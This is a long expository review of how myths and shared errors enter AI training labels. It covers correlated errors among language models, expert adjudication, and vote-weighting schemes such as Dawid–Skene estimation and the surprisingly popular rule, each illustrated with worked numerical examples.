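AI systems now produce many of the labels that people used to produce. If different models make different mistakes, a majority vote among them should remove most myths. If eleven models each endorsed 24% of a list of myths, as GPT-4o did, and erred independently, a majority would endorse only about 3% of the list. If they all endorsed the same myths, the majority would endorse 24%, the same as a single model.

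Real models lie between these extremes, and their errors overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

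Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Newer studies point the same way:

| Study | Task | How far errors overlapped |
|---|---|---|
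| Kim and colleagues | General multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time (chance: 33%) |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Questions on Colombian law | Same wrong answer 87% of the time |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 568 forecasting questions | Average correlation between models' errors of 0.77 |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

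The forecasting result may not reflect shared misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasters who rely on the same public information will all be wrong when something surprising happens, even if none of them holds a false belief. The wrong answers about Colombian law look more like misconceptions, although the study attributes them to the models and doesn't show that people share them.

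### Old errors in AI-made labels

Some researchers already use agreement among models as a substitute for checked answers. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, propose having 10 to 15 models label each text and keeping the majority label. They tested 11 models on tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. The consensus came close to the human labels, scoring as high as 0.987 out of 1 on one task.

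The protocol's checks for doubtful labels rely mostly on disagreement between models, though it doesn't treat agreement as proof that a label is correct. It estimates each model's skill by how often the model matches the consensus, then gives more skilled models more weight when calculating how uncertain a label is. If ten models label a myth as true and one labels it as false, the protocol will report high confidence in the wrong label and slightly lower its skill estimate for the model that was right. An optional comparison with human labels could catch the error, but only if the labelers knew the myth was false. The trial's good results don't settle how the protocol would handle popular myths, because such myths wouldn't matter on the tasks it used.

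A single AI judge can also pass on its own errors. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge that has learned a myth will therefore mark down a model that corrects it.

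For a human mistake to pass from raters to a later model, a judge would first have to learn it from the raters, and the later model would then have to learn it from the judge. Several studies bear on the second step, including Kim and colleagues' results on grading and Dandapanthula and colleagues' calculation that a deliberately biased judge can make a model much less accurate. The first step is harder to establish, because a judge that endorses a myth could have learned it from pretraining text rather than from raters. None of these studies follows a particular human error from the raters to the later model.

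When asked neutrally, the models Koopman and Zuccon tested endorsed far fewer well-known myths than people did, so labels from such models would probably still contain fewer of these errors than labels from a crowd. This advantage may shrink if the labeling model is given a prompt in which the user takes the myth for granted, since the chatbots Richter and colleagues tested did no better than people on such prompts. Asking the model about the claim alone first would avoid this problem but add a step.

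Text written by models can also pass on a falsehood without asserting it. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports that when researchers fed models' output back to models as source material, complete false claims appeared more often, but the models endorsed them less explicitly, sometimes repeating them in cautious wording or attributing them to someone else. A developer who screened new training text only for outright endorsements of a myth would miss these passages.

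## Replacing or checking crowd labels with expert judgement

The memory professors that Simons and Chabris surveyed rejected nearly all the false statements that most of the public accepted. An obvious remedy for mislabelled myths is therefore expert adjudication, in which a qualified person, usually with access to sources, chooses the label or overrules the crowd's.

Experts can replace or check crowd labels at several stages. They can write the answer key before anyone answers a question, as specialists did for the 2,500 very hard questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They can label every item themselves, which is the most thorough and most expensive option. Or a crowd can label everything while experts either settle the items raters disagree on or audit a random sample.

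### Disputed items or a random sample

Paying experts to review only the labels that raters dispute misses most misconceptions that nearly everyone holds, because raters who share a misconception rarely disagree about it. Audits that look for disagreement have the same problem. The approach looks efficient because a label that all the raters support is usually right.

Suppose five raters each mark 10,000 statements true or false. On 9,800 ordinary statements, each rater is right 90% of the time. The other 200 are about learning styles, which 93% of the raters get wrong. The developer could send experts every statement on which the raters split three to two, about 802 in all, or spend the same money on 802 statements drawn at random. If the experts are always right, these are the expected results:

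| | Only 3–2 splits | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the experts check | 802 | 802 |
| Wrong labels they correct | 87 | 23 |
| Corrections about learning styles | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong labels that remain | 196 | 261 |

Checking the splits corrects almost four times as many labels, so it raises overall accuracy more. But it leaves 192 of the 200 learning-styles labels wrong, and the developer has no sign of this because the experts never looked at the statements on which the raters agreed. The random audit corrects few labels directly, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate (2.8%), and about 16 of the 23 errors it finds concern learning styles. The developer can then search for every other statement about learning styles and fix those labels too.

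A mixture is probably best. Checking 200 statements at random, a quarter of the budget, would include at least one learning-styles statement 98% of the time. But if the 200 statements were about 200 different myths, finding one would not help the developer find the others.

Researchers can also use models to select which labels experts check. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models to re-label examples from four public datasets that label whether one text is consistent with another. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then judged the examples where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. They found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. These are minimum rates, because the researchers counted a label as correct whenever the models agreed with it. Like a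 committee of reward models, this method misses any false belief that the models share with the raters.

### Crowd and expert labels on the same items

Experts do much better than crowds on some tasks and no better on others. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), both groups judged the accuracy of chatbot answers. The crowd workers' judgements gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The experts were good at spotting the errors but missed some.

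*NoiseBench* (2024) compares labels for the names of people, places and other entities in about 400 news articles. When 47 crowd workers labelled the names, the majority vote had an error rate of 36.6%. Choosing the correct label whenever at least one worker had given it still left 15.3% wrong, so no method of choosing among the workers' answers could have done better. Expert labels usually have error rates below 10%.

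Crowd labels have matched expert labels in medicine. For *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017), researchers trained the same kind of model on each group's labels to find sentences that say one thing causes another. The crowd-trained model reached an F1 score of 0.642 and the expert-trained one 0.638, where 1 would mean finding every such sentence and nothing else. The crowd's figure is its best across several cut-offs, so the result is best read as a tie. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) reports no significant difference between crowds and experts on medical sentences and news events when workers' answers were combined by a method more elaborate than a majority vote.

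The tie between crowds and experts on the medical task is not very surprising, because a worker can tell that a sentence says a drug causes headaches without knowing whether it does. Misconceptions do harm when raters must recall the fact themselves, so the tie is poor evidence that crowds could replace experts on popular myths. No published experiment appears to have compared models trained on crowd and expert labels for the same set of myths.

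### Looking the answer up

Much of an expert's advantage may come from checking, which a model with a search engine can also do. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, splits an answer into individual claims, rewrites each to make sense alone, searches Google, and uses a language model to check whether the results support the claim. They reported that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human annotators.

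*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares people with GPT-4o on pairs of long answers with planted errors. People scored 77%, not counting ties. GPT-4o scored 63% when simply asked for the better text, and 81% with a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. But a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first raised its score to 78% without search, and adding search raised that only to 80%.

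SAFE checks statements against search snippets rather than the full pages, so it can miss supporting evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives the example of a statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in many plays. SAFE marked it as unsupported because the search snippets didn't include the several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page that support it. A newer checker, BAFE, agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did.

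The gap is wider on specialist claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on claims from long AI-written research reports. Using GPT-4.1, SAFE was right on 55.9% of the claims, while the paper's own checker, which searches for documents and then asks detailed questions about each one, was right on 83.4%. With GPT-5, the new checker was right on 87.2%. The comparison favours the new checker because experts had revised the answer key partly in response to its objections.

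The tool built on SAFE uses a language model to decide which search results to trust. This is risky for famous myths, because most of the models Koopman and Zuccon tested endorsed more such myths when given a passage defending them.

Human annotators also gain from having to look things up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a test in which the same annotators curated three similar sets of preference data, each used to train a reward model. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose 0.4 points above its starting level. When they also had notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points, and under the full protocol it was 3.2. That protocol requires a search for any task that involves fact-checking, so annotators can't skip it just because they feel sure. It also allows help from AI models, so it is unclear how much of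 the gain came from the search requirement.

### Rubrics written by specialists

Developers now often have experts write the grading rubrics and a model apply them. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench, and 182 legal and financial professionals contributed to PRBench, a similar project. The 38 experts who worked on ProfBench were banned from using language models. ProfBench's tests showed that a model grades too generously when it also wrote the rubric.

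With a rubric, a grader can penalise a misconception without knowing that it is false. For example, a physician could write a criterion that deducts points for saying that antibiotics cure colds, and the grader would only need to recognise the claim. Many real criteria likewise describe content to avoid. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers reused HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, and 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria involved were of this kind.

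OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which tests answers to questions that clinicians ask in their work. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The benchmark's 525 cases are already part of a larger one, *InclusionMed* (2026).

Some researchers also train on such rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that starts from HealthBench's physician-written criteria and adapts them as training proceeds. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether the physicians were needed at all. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards, then scored it on 1,000 others:

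| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An AI judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close to separate. A model can apparently turn a good reference answer into a rubric as well as a physician can, but it does worse without the reference answer. For myths, this suggests using experts' time to get the answer right and having a model write the rubric. However, HealthBench's own physicians set the standard for all four scores, so the experiment can't reveal an error that those physicians share.

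### How often experts are wrong

Expert-written answer keys can contain many errors, as Humanity's Last Exam shows. The research company FutureHouse found that published evidence conflicted with about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers later did their own check and estimated the rate at 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 questions that researchers reviewed closely.

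In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside specialists and several AI models. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many of the revisions repaired only the notation or the worked solution, not the answer. Leading models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the reviewers had changed the question or the answer. The method itself produced some of that rise, because the reviewers had used the models' answers to help find suspicious items.

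These rates overstate how often experts are wrong about ordinary facts. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition because correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so about 21% of the questions in the finished exam have a wrong key. Any benchmark that keeps questions because models' answers were marked wrong has this problem to some degree, including TruthfulQA, which selected some of its questions this way.

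Experts can do poorly even in their own field if the task is long and tiring. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in the field they were judging. Each specialist picked the three AI-written reports they felt most sure about and checked 40 claims in each. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and about four in five of those contained a planted error. The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. They would have scored about 80% by rejecting every claim, so they were evidently too willing to believe plausible ones.

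The same specialists did much better when they reviewed a search agent's objections to their labels. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent each time. In the first round, specialists kept a right answer despite the agent's bad advice on 13.3% of the tests and gave one up on only 2.8%. But on another 11.2% the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and none of those labels improved. When Huang and colleagues simulated checking only a random half of the objections in each round, accuracy still reached 85.3% after three rounds.

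Physicians often disagree about answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion, usually two per case. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. If every criterion had one right verdict, at least about 11% of the individual judgements would have to be wrong. Who the physician was accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few eccentric graders don't explain the disagreement. Prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording had more than twice the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no difference.

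Other panels gave similar results. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed on 84% of paired verdicts about whether an answer was correct. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compares two groups of physicians over 82,500 decisions and finds substantial agreement, though the level varies a good deal depending on which model wrote the answers. A single expert's label is therefore noisy, and a developer who wants reliable labels needs several experts or a written source.

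### When a whole profession is mistaken

Adding experts doesn't help if they have all learned the same error. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was a major cause. A panel of physicians labelling answers in 1980 would have agreed on the wrong cause, for the same reason that a crowd agrees on the wrong colour for the sun.

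A developer would naturally hire teachers to label answers about classrooms, but most teachers still believe in learning styles, so they would mostly confirm the crowd's mistake. The developer needs people who have studied the particular claim, and has to know something about the claim to find them.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's rubrics rest on physicians' individual judgement, with no formal link to the medical evidence. It instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them. This should reduce the influence of any one physician's quirks, but guidelines can be wrong too. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of high-risk children to avoid peanuts until the age of three, and a large trial in 2015 found that eating them early prevented most cases of the allergy. The recorded source is the more useful part of the proposal,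 because it lets the developer find every label that depended on a guideline if that guideline changes.

### What an expert label costs

Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. Their checker cost $1.16 per claim. Handling ten related claims together reduced this to $0.21, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. For simpler tasks, Nahum and colleagues estimate that labels from language models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than labels from people.

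If checking a claim takes 25 minutes, checking one claim in every comparison in Anthropic's early dataset would take about 68,000 hours. Checking the 266 misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues collected would take about 111 hours, and probably far less, because reference works already cover most of them. It is therefore practical for a developer to have experts check each misconception once and then use a model to find the answers that repeat it. Random audits are still needed to find misconceptions that aren't on the list.

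### Contested questions

People may object even to accurate experts, because whoever appoints them may impose one side's view on questions that divide the public. For example, when Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States, he called them too politically biased. The concern is stronger for training labels, because users never see them and they can affect answers to millions of people.

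The usual reply is that experts should judge only settled facts and leave value judgements to others. Research can establish whether matching lessons to learning styles improves results, but not how much say children should have in how they are taught. *Skywork-Reward-V2* applies a version of this by tagging each preference pair for objectivity and controversy and giving annotators different guidelines for each type.

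The reply works for the colour of the sun, but many expert judgements mix facts with values. Whether a chatbot should send someone to hospital depends on how likely the danger is and how much risk is acceptable, and HealthBench's physicians split on 26% of cases about emergency referrals. Sorting facts from values is also unreliable. When Borgohain and Mariathas asked three language models to classify HealthBench criteria as factual, procedural or normative, one classified 71% of them as normative and another 91%.

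Public controversy is a particularly bad guide to which questions are settled. Only about half of Americans in the National Science Foundation's survey knew that humans developed from earlier species, so a developer who left every divisive question to the public would leave evolution to them too. The mistaken belief that students learn better when taught in their preferred learning style would go unchecked, because it would look uncontroversial. Disagreement among people who study the exact question is a better test, although it failed for ulcers because most experts once agreed on the wrong cause.

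When specialists are divided, a developer can leave the label out of training. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 undecided questions in a separate set, with a note on the expertise needed to resolve each one. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers couldn't settle most of those in the humanities and social sciences, or most of those in physics and engineering. This suggests that "undecided" often meant the right specialist wasn't available, not that the question was a matter of values.

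Publishing the evidence for each label, as Huang and colleagues do, lets critics challenge a particular decision without rejecting the experts altogether, though someone still has to choose who reviews the challenges.

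## Weighting raters by confidence, track record or predictions about others

Experts are expensive, but an ordinary panel of raters may already include someone who knows the right answer. In Macdonald and colleagues' largest group, 7% rejected the learning-styles claim. If a developer could identify those raters without already knowing the answer, their votes could correct the label.

Most attempts to do this replace the majority vote with a weighted one. Rater $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and has the weight $w_i$, and the label is the answer $k$ with the largest total:

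$$W_k = \sum_{i:\, a_i = k} w_i$$

A majority vote counts every rater equally. Votes can instead be weighted by how sure the raters are, how often they agree with each other, or how well they do on test questions. Under a newer rule without weights, raters predict one another's answers.

Developers have mostly used a cruder form of weighting, keeping some workers and dropping others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which filtered InstructGPT's workers partly by agreement, with Anthropic, which in its early work banned a few very poor workers but otherwise did not filter workers this way. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

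### How sure the raters are

Suppose each rater picks one of two answers and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. The developer can treat 80% confidence as a probability of 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the other, average these probabilities over all raters, and pick the answer whose average is above one half.

This rule rejects a myth only if the people who know better are much surer than the believers. If 60% of raters hold the myth and are 80% sure of it on average, the other 40% must be more than 95% sure on average that it is false. If 93% hold it, as with learning styles, the rule accepts the myth once its believers average 54% confidence, whatever the others report.

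Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested whether the more confident person is more often right. Participants answered two-option questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident people would not dominate, put participants into hypothetical pairs, and took the more confident member's answer to each question. On a typical set of visual puzzles, these answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

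Koriat then turned to two experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. These deliberately included pairs that fool most people, the visual equivalent of a popular myth. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Answer used | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The more confident person's | 85.9% | 19.9% |
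| The better individual's | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The less confident person's | about 79% | 31.9% |

On items that most people got wrong (consensually wrong items), following the more confident person was worse than always following either member of the pair. Koriat found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions. The more confident person is probably right when two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong when they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

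In Koriat's explanation, confidence tracks how common an answer is because people draw a few cues from a largely shared pool and feel sure when those cues agree. Suppose 70% of the cues about Australia's capital point to Sydney and the rest to Canberra, and each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. All three cues will agree for 44% of the people who answer Sydney, but for only 12.5% of those who answer Canberra. The Sydney group is therefore more confident, although nobody in it knows what anyone else answered.

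A developer can't fix this by following the less confident raters instead. Their answers were still wrong about two-thirds of the time on the misleading items, and were almost seven percentage points less accurate than the confident answers on the others. A developer who can't tell which items are misleading will usually do better by following the confident raters, even though this makes results on the misleading items worse.

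Confidence sometimes favours the myth less clearly. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes (the capital is Harrisburg), and the two sides were about equally sure, so weighting answers by confidence still produced the wrong answer.

### How often raters agree with each other

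A rater's record of agreement is easier to obtain than confidence, because any dataset with several raters per item already contains it. The standard way to use it is Dawid–Skene estimation, named after the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, which holds the probability that the rater gives each label when the right label is "true" and when it is "false". Nobody knows the right labels, so the method estimates them at the same time as the matrices:

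1. Start with the majority's label for every item.
2. Estimate each rater's matrix by comparing their answers with the current labels.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with better matrices.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The third step uses the formula

$$P(t_j = k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_i \theta^{(i)}_{k,\,a_{ij}}$$

where $t_j$ is the right label for item $j$, $\pi_k$ is the share of items with label $k$, and $\theta^{(i)}_{k,\,a_{ij}}$ is the estimated probability that rater $i$ gives the answer they gave when the right label is $k$. If both labels are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, the formula becomes a weighted vote with

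$$w_i = \ln\frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the rater's accuracy. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that when the accuracies are known and the raters err independently, no other way of combining two-option answers is right more often.

The method works well against careless workers, whose answers don't match anyone else's. But when most raters share a misconception, the informed rater looks careless. Suppose five raters judge 100 statements. On 80 ordinary statements, each rater is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The other 20 are myths that four raters believe and the fifth knows to be false.

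| | Real accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Weight from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four believers | 72% | 92% | 2.5 |
| The informed rater | 92% | 72% | 1.0 |

The estimated accuracies are the real ones swapped round. If the developer uses these weights to assign new labels, every label stays the same, so repeating the process changes nothing.

Even weighting raters by their real accuracies would leave the myths mislabeled. Each believer would get a weight of 0.9 and the informed rater 2.4, so the four believers would still win by 3.8 to 2.4. The formula counts their votes as four separate pieces of evidence, although all four share one mistake. To outvote four people with an estimated accuracy of 80%, a lone dissenter would need an estimated accuracy above 99.6%.

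### Test questions with known answers

A developer can avoid this circularity with calibration weighting, which measures raters' accuracy on questions with known answers. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) describes the most widely used version for panels of experts, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Each expert estimates some "seed" quantities whose true values are known. The expert's weight then depends on how well their stated probabilities matched the outcomes and on how informative their estimates were, since an expert could give ranges so wide that they always contain the true value but tell the developer nothing.

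The choice of test questions determines whether this weighting helps with myths. If the five raters in the example took a test of ordinary statements, they would all score about 90% and receive equal weights, so the weighted vote would still mislabel the myths. On a test of other popular myths, the believers might score 30% and the informed rater 90%. The formula would give each believer a weight of −0.8 and the informed rater 2.2, so the weighted vote would select the correct answer.

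Those weights would work badly on the 80 ordinary statements, where the believers are usually right but the formula would treat their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Setting the negative weights to zero avoids this, but leaves the informed rater to label everything alone, with 90% accuracy on ordinary statements instead of the 99% that a majority of five would reach. The developer therefore needs one set of weights for myths and another for everything else, and has to know which statements are myths.

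It is also unclear how well rejecting one myth predicts rejecting another. In Macdonald and colleagues' survey, most people with neuroscience training rejected the claim that people use 10% of their brains but accepted the one about learning styles. A test on the first myth would have given most of them a high weight and carried their mistake about the second into the labels. The test questions probably need to come from the same narrow subject as the labels, and an expert has to write the answer key.

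Broader tests can still be useful when raters need broad knowledge, such as the political knowledge relevant to the crowds that judged news in Godel and colleagues' study.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that needs no test questions and no record of past answers. Each rater answers the question and predicts what percentage of the other raters will give each answer. The developer compares each answer's real share of the votes, $v_k$, with the average prediction of that share, $q_k$. With two options, the label is the answer for which

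$$v_k - q_k > 0$$

This is the surprisingly popular answer, the one that more people give than people predicted would give it.

The rule assumes that people who know Philadelphia isn't the capital usually also know that many others think it is. People who believe it is the capital have no reason to expect much disagreement. Both groups therefore predict more "yes" votes than are actually cast.

To show why this should work, Prelec and colleagues built a model with idealised raters. The raters know that if Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would say yes, and that if it weren't, 67% would, because many would be misled by the city's size and fame. They don't know which of these situations they are in, so each uses their own hunch as evidence. A rater who leans towards yes thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts a "yes" share of

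$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 95\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 67\% \approx 86\%$$

A rater who leans towards no puts that chance at one in six and predicts that 71% of raters will say yes. Since two-thirds of the raters lean towards yes, the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% say yes, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

The researchers paired this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). They chose the numbers so that the votes and confidence would be identical:

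| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it must get one of them wrong. Raters' predictions about others distinguish the two questions.

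The argument holds for two-option questions in general. An answer gets a larger share of the votes in a world where it is right than in one where it is wrong. Each rater's prediction is a blend of those two shares, so the average prediction for the right answer is lower than its actual share. The proof assumes very many raters who reason correctly and share background knowledge, including how people would vote in each world.

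Small panels would be enough if real raters behaved like this. With five idealised raters, the rule would label the Philadelphia question correctly 87% of the time, compared with 21% for a majority vote. On the Columbia question, the rule would be correct 95% of the time and a majority vote 79%, so correcting the myth would not make labels for the ordinary fact less accurate.

### How well the rule worked with people

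Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items: statements about state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and artworks that gallery staff and students priced. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which respondents were also asked their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, which implies that weighting by confidence alone cut majority vote's errors by about 15%.

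The professionals in the art study shared a bias: they tended to guess low because most artworks are cheap. When shown a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from a half to about a quarter.

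The rule helped most on state capitals, where it cut errors by 48%. Conditions there were nearly ideal for it. Every statement named a state's most populous city as its capital, so one familiar cue caused most of the mistakes. The raters were students and other people at MIT and Princeton, many of whom probably knew both the right answer and the usual wrong one.

On 80 trivia statements, the rule made only 14% fewer errors. This result is probably the better guide to data labelling, because the statements covered miscellaneous facts and the 39 raters came from Mechanical Turk. The researchers had balanced the statements so that the majority was wrong about as often as it was right in pilot tests. The rule still corrected few errors because the workers' predictions contained little information. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.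 The average prediction lay between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia statements, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies.

### When the predictions are too cautious

The rule can correct a myth only if some raters know the truth and expect to be outnumbered. These raters are a minority, so their predictions have only a limited effect on the average, and those who believe the myth must also expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

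The averages that Prelec and colleagues report can be used to estimate how large a false majority the rule can overturn. In the trivia study, people who marked a statement true predicted on average that 59% of the others would do the same, and people who marked it false predicted that 45% would mark it true. If a share $m$ of raters believes a false statement, the average prediction is $0.59m + 0.45(1 - m)$. The rule rejects the statement only if this average exceeds $m$, which requires $m$ to be below 52%. In the state-capital studies the two predictions were 73% and 49%, which raises the limit to 64%. Predictions vary by question, and believers in the Philadelphia claim expected almost everyone to agree, so the rule will sometimes overturn larger majorities. But with typical predictions from crowd workers, it would correct only myths that divide the raters almost evenly.

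The most popular myths are the hardest for the rule to correct. It would reject the learning-styles claim, which 93% believed, only if the average prediction of agreement were above 93%. Even if every sceptic predicted that all the others believed it, the believers would need to predict at least 92.5% agreement. People seldom give such extreme numbers unless a question seems trivial. If the believers predicted 85%, the myth would be surprisingly popular, and the rule would keep the wrong label.

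The rule can also mislabel claims that the majority judges correctly. For example, people who believe that humans use only 10% of their brains may consider it a remarkable fact that few others know. If 36% of raters believed it, as in Macdonald and colleagues' survey, but raters predicted on average that only 30% would, the claim would be surprisingly popular and the rule would label it true.

Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule finds the answer that best fits the raters' evidence, so the result will be misleading if the evidence is. Asking doctors in 1980 about their colleagues' opinions would not have revealed the real cause of most stomach ulcers.

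### Later tests on rankings

Later work has mostly extended the rule to rankings, beginning with *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021). In the largest public test, *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026), 1,152 Mechanical Turk workers ranked four or five countries by population, films by earnings, or paintings by auction price. Most also predicted how others would rank the same items.

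The predictions usually helped a great deal. Hosseini and colleagues measured accuracy by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When workers gave complete rankings of four countries for both their votes and their predictions, the score rose from 0.35 with votes alone to 0.72 with predictions. For sets of four paintings, where votes alone did slightly worse than random ordering would on average, it rose from −0.10 to 0.56.

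The gains were much smaller when workers named only their top choice and the choice they thought would be most common. With one of the three standard ways of combining these results into a full ranking, using the predictions made the ranking slightly worse (0.38 compared with 0.41 for sets of four). This top-choice format is the closest to a preference label, in which a rater picks one answer from a pair. A rater who predicted a percentage, as in the original method, would supply more information than one who named only the answer they expected to be more popular.

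Hosseini and colleagues also cite trials on forecasts, including forecasts of American football results. Forecasting differs from judging popular myths because nobody can yet know the right answer when the raters vote.

### Language models as the raters

Researchers have tried the same rules on panels of AI models. Yao, Mathew and colleagues extended Dawid–Skene estimation to language models, treating each as an annotator. Ai and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule and found that it can do worse than a majority vote among models.

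They estimated what each model's answer implied about the others' answers from how often pairs of models had agreed on a large set of questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. They proved that if every model does at least as well as guessing and the models err independently, the right answer's average lead is smaller under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority vote. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

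One of their examples shows why. Two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's answer predicts the other's. This brings the right answer's expected total to 2.33 of the four votes. It gets only two, fewer than expected, so the rule picks the wrong answer. The rule discounts expected agreement even when that agreement comes from knowledge.

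This doesn't settle how the rule would perform on myths, because a misconception that most models share violates both of the proof's assumptions. Ai and colleagues think the rule does badly because language models have fewer of the systematic biases that it corrects in people. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt that models have fewer of these biases on every subject.

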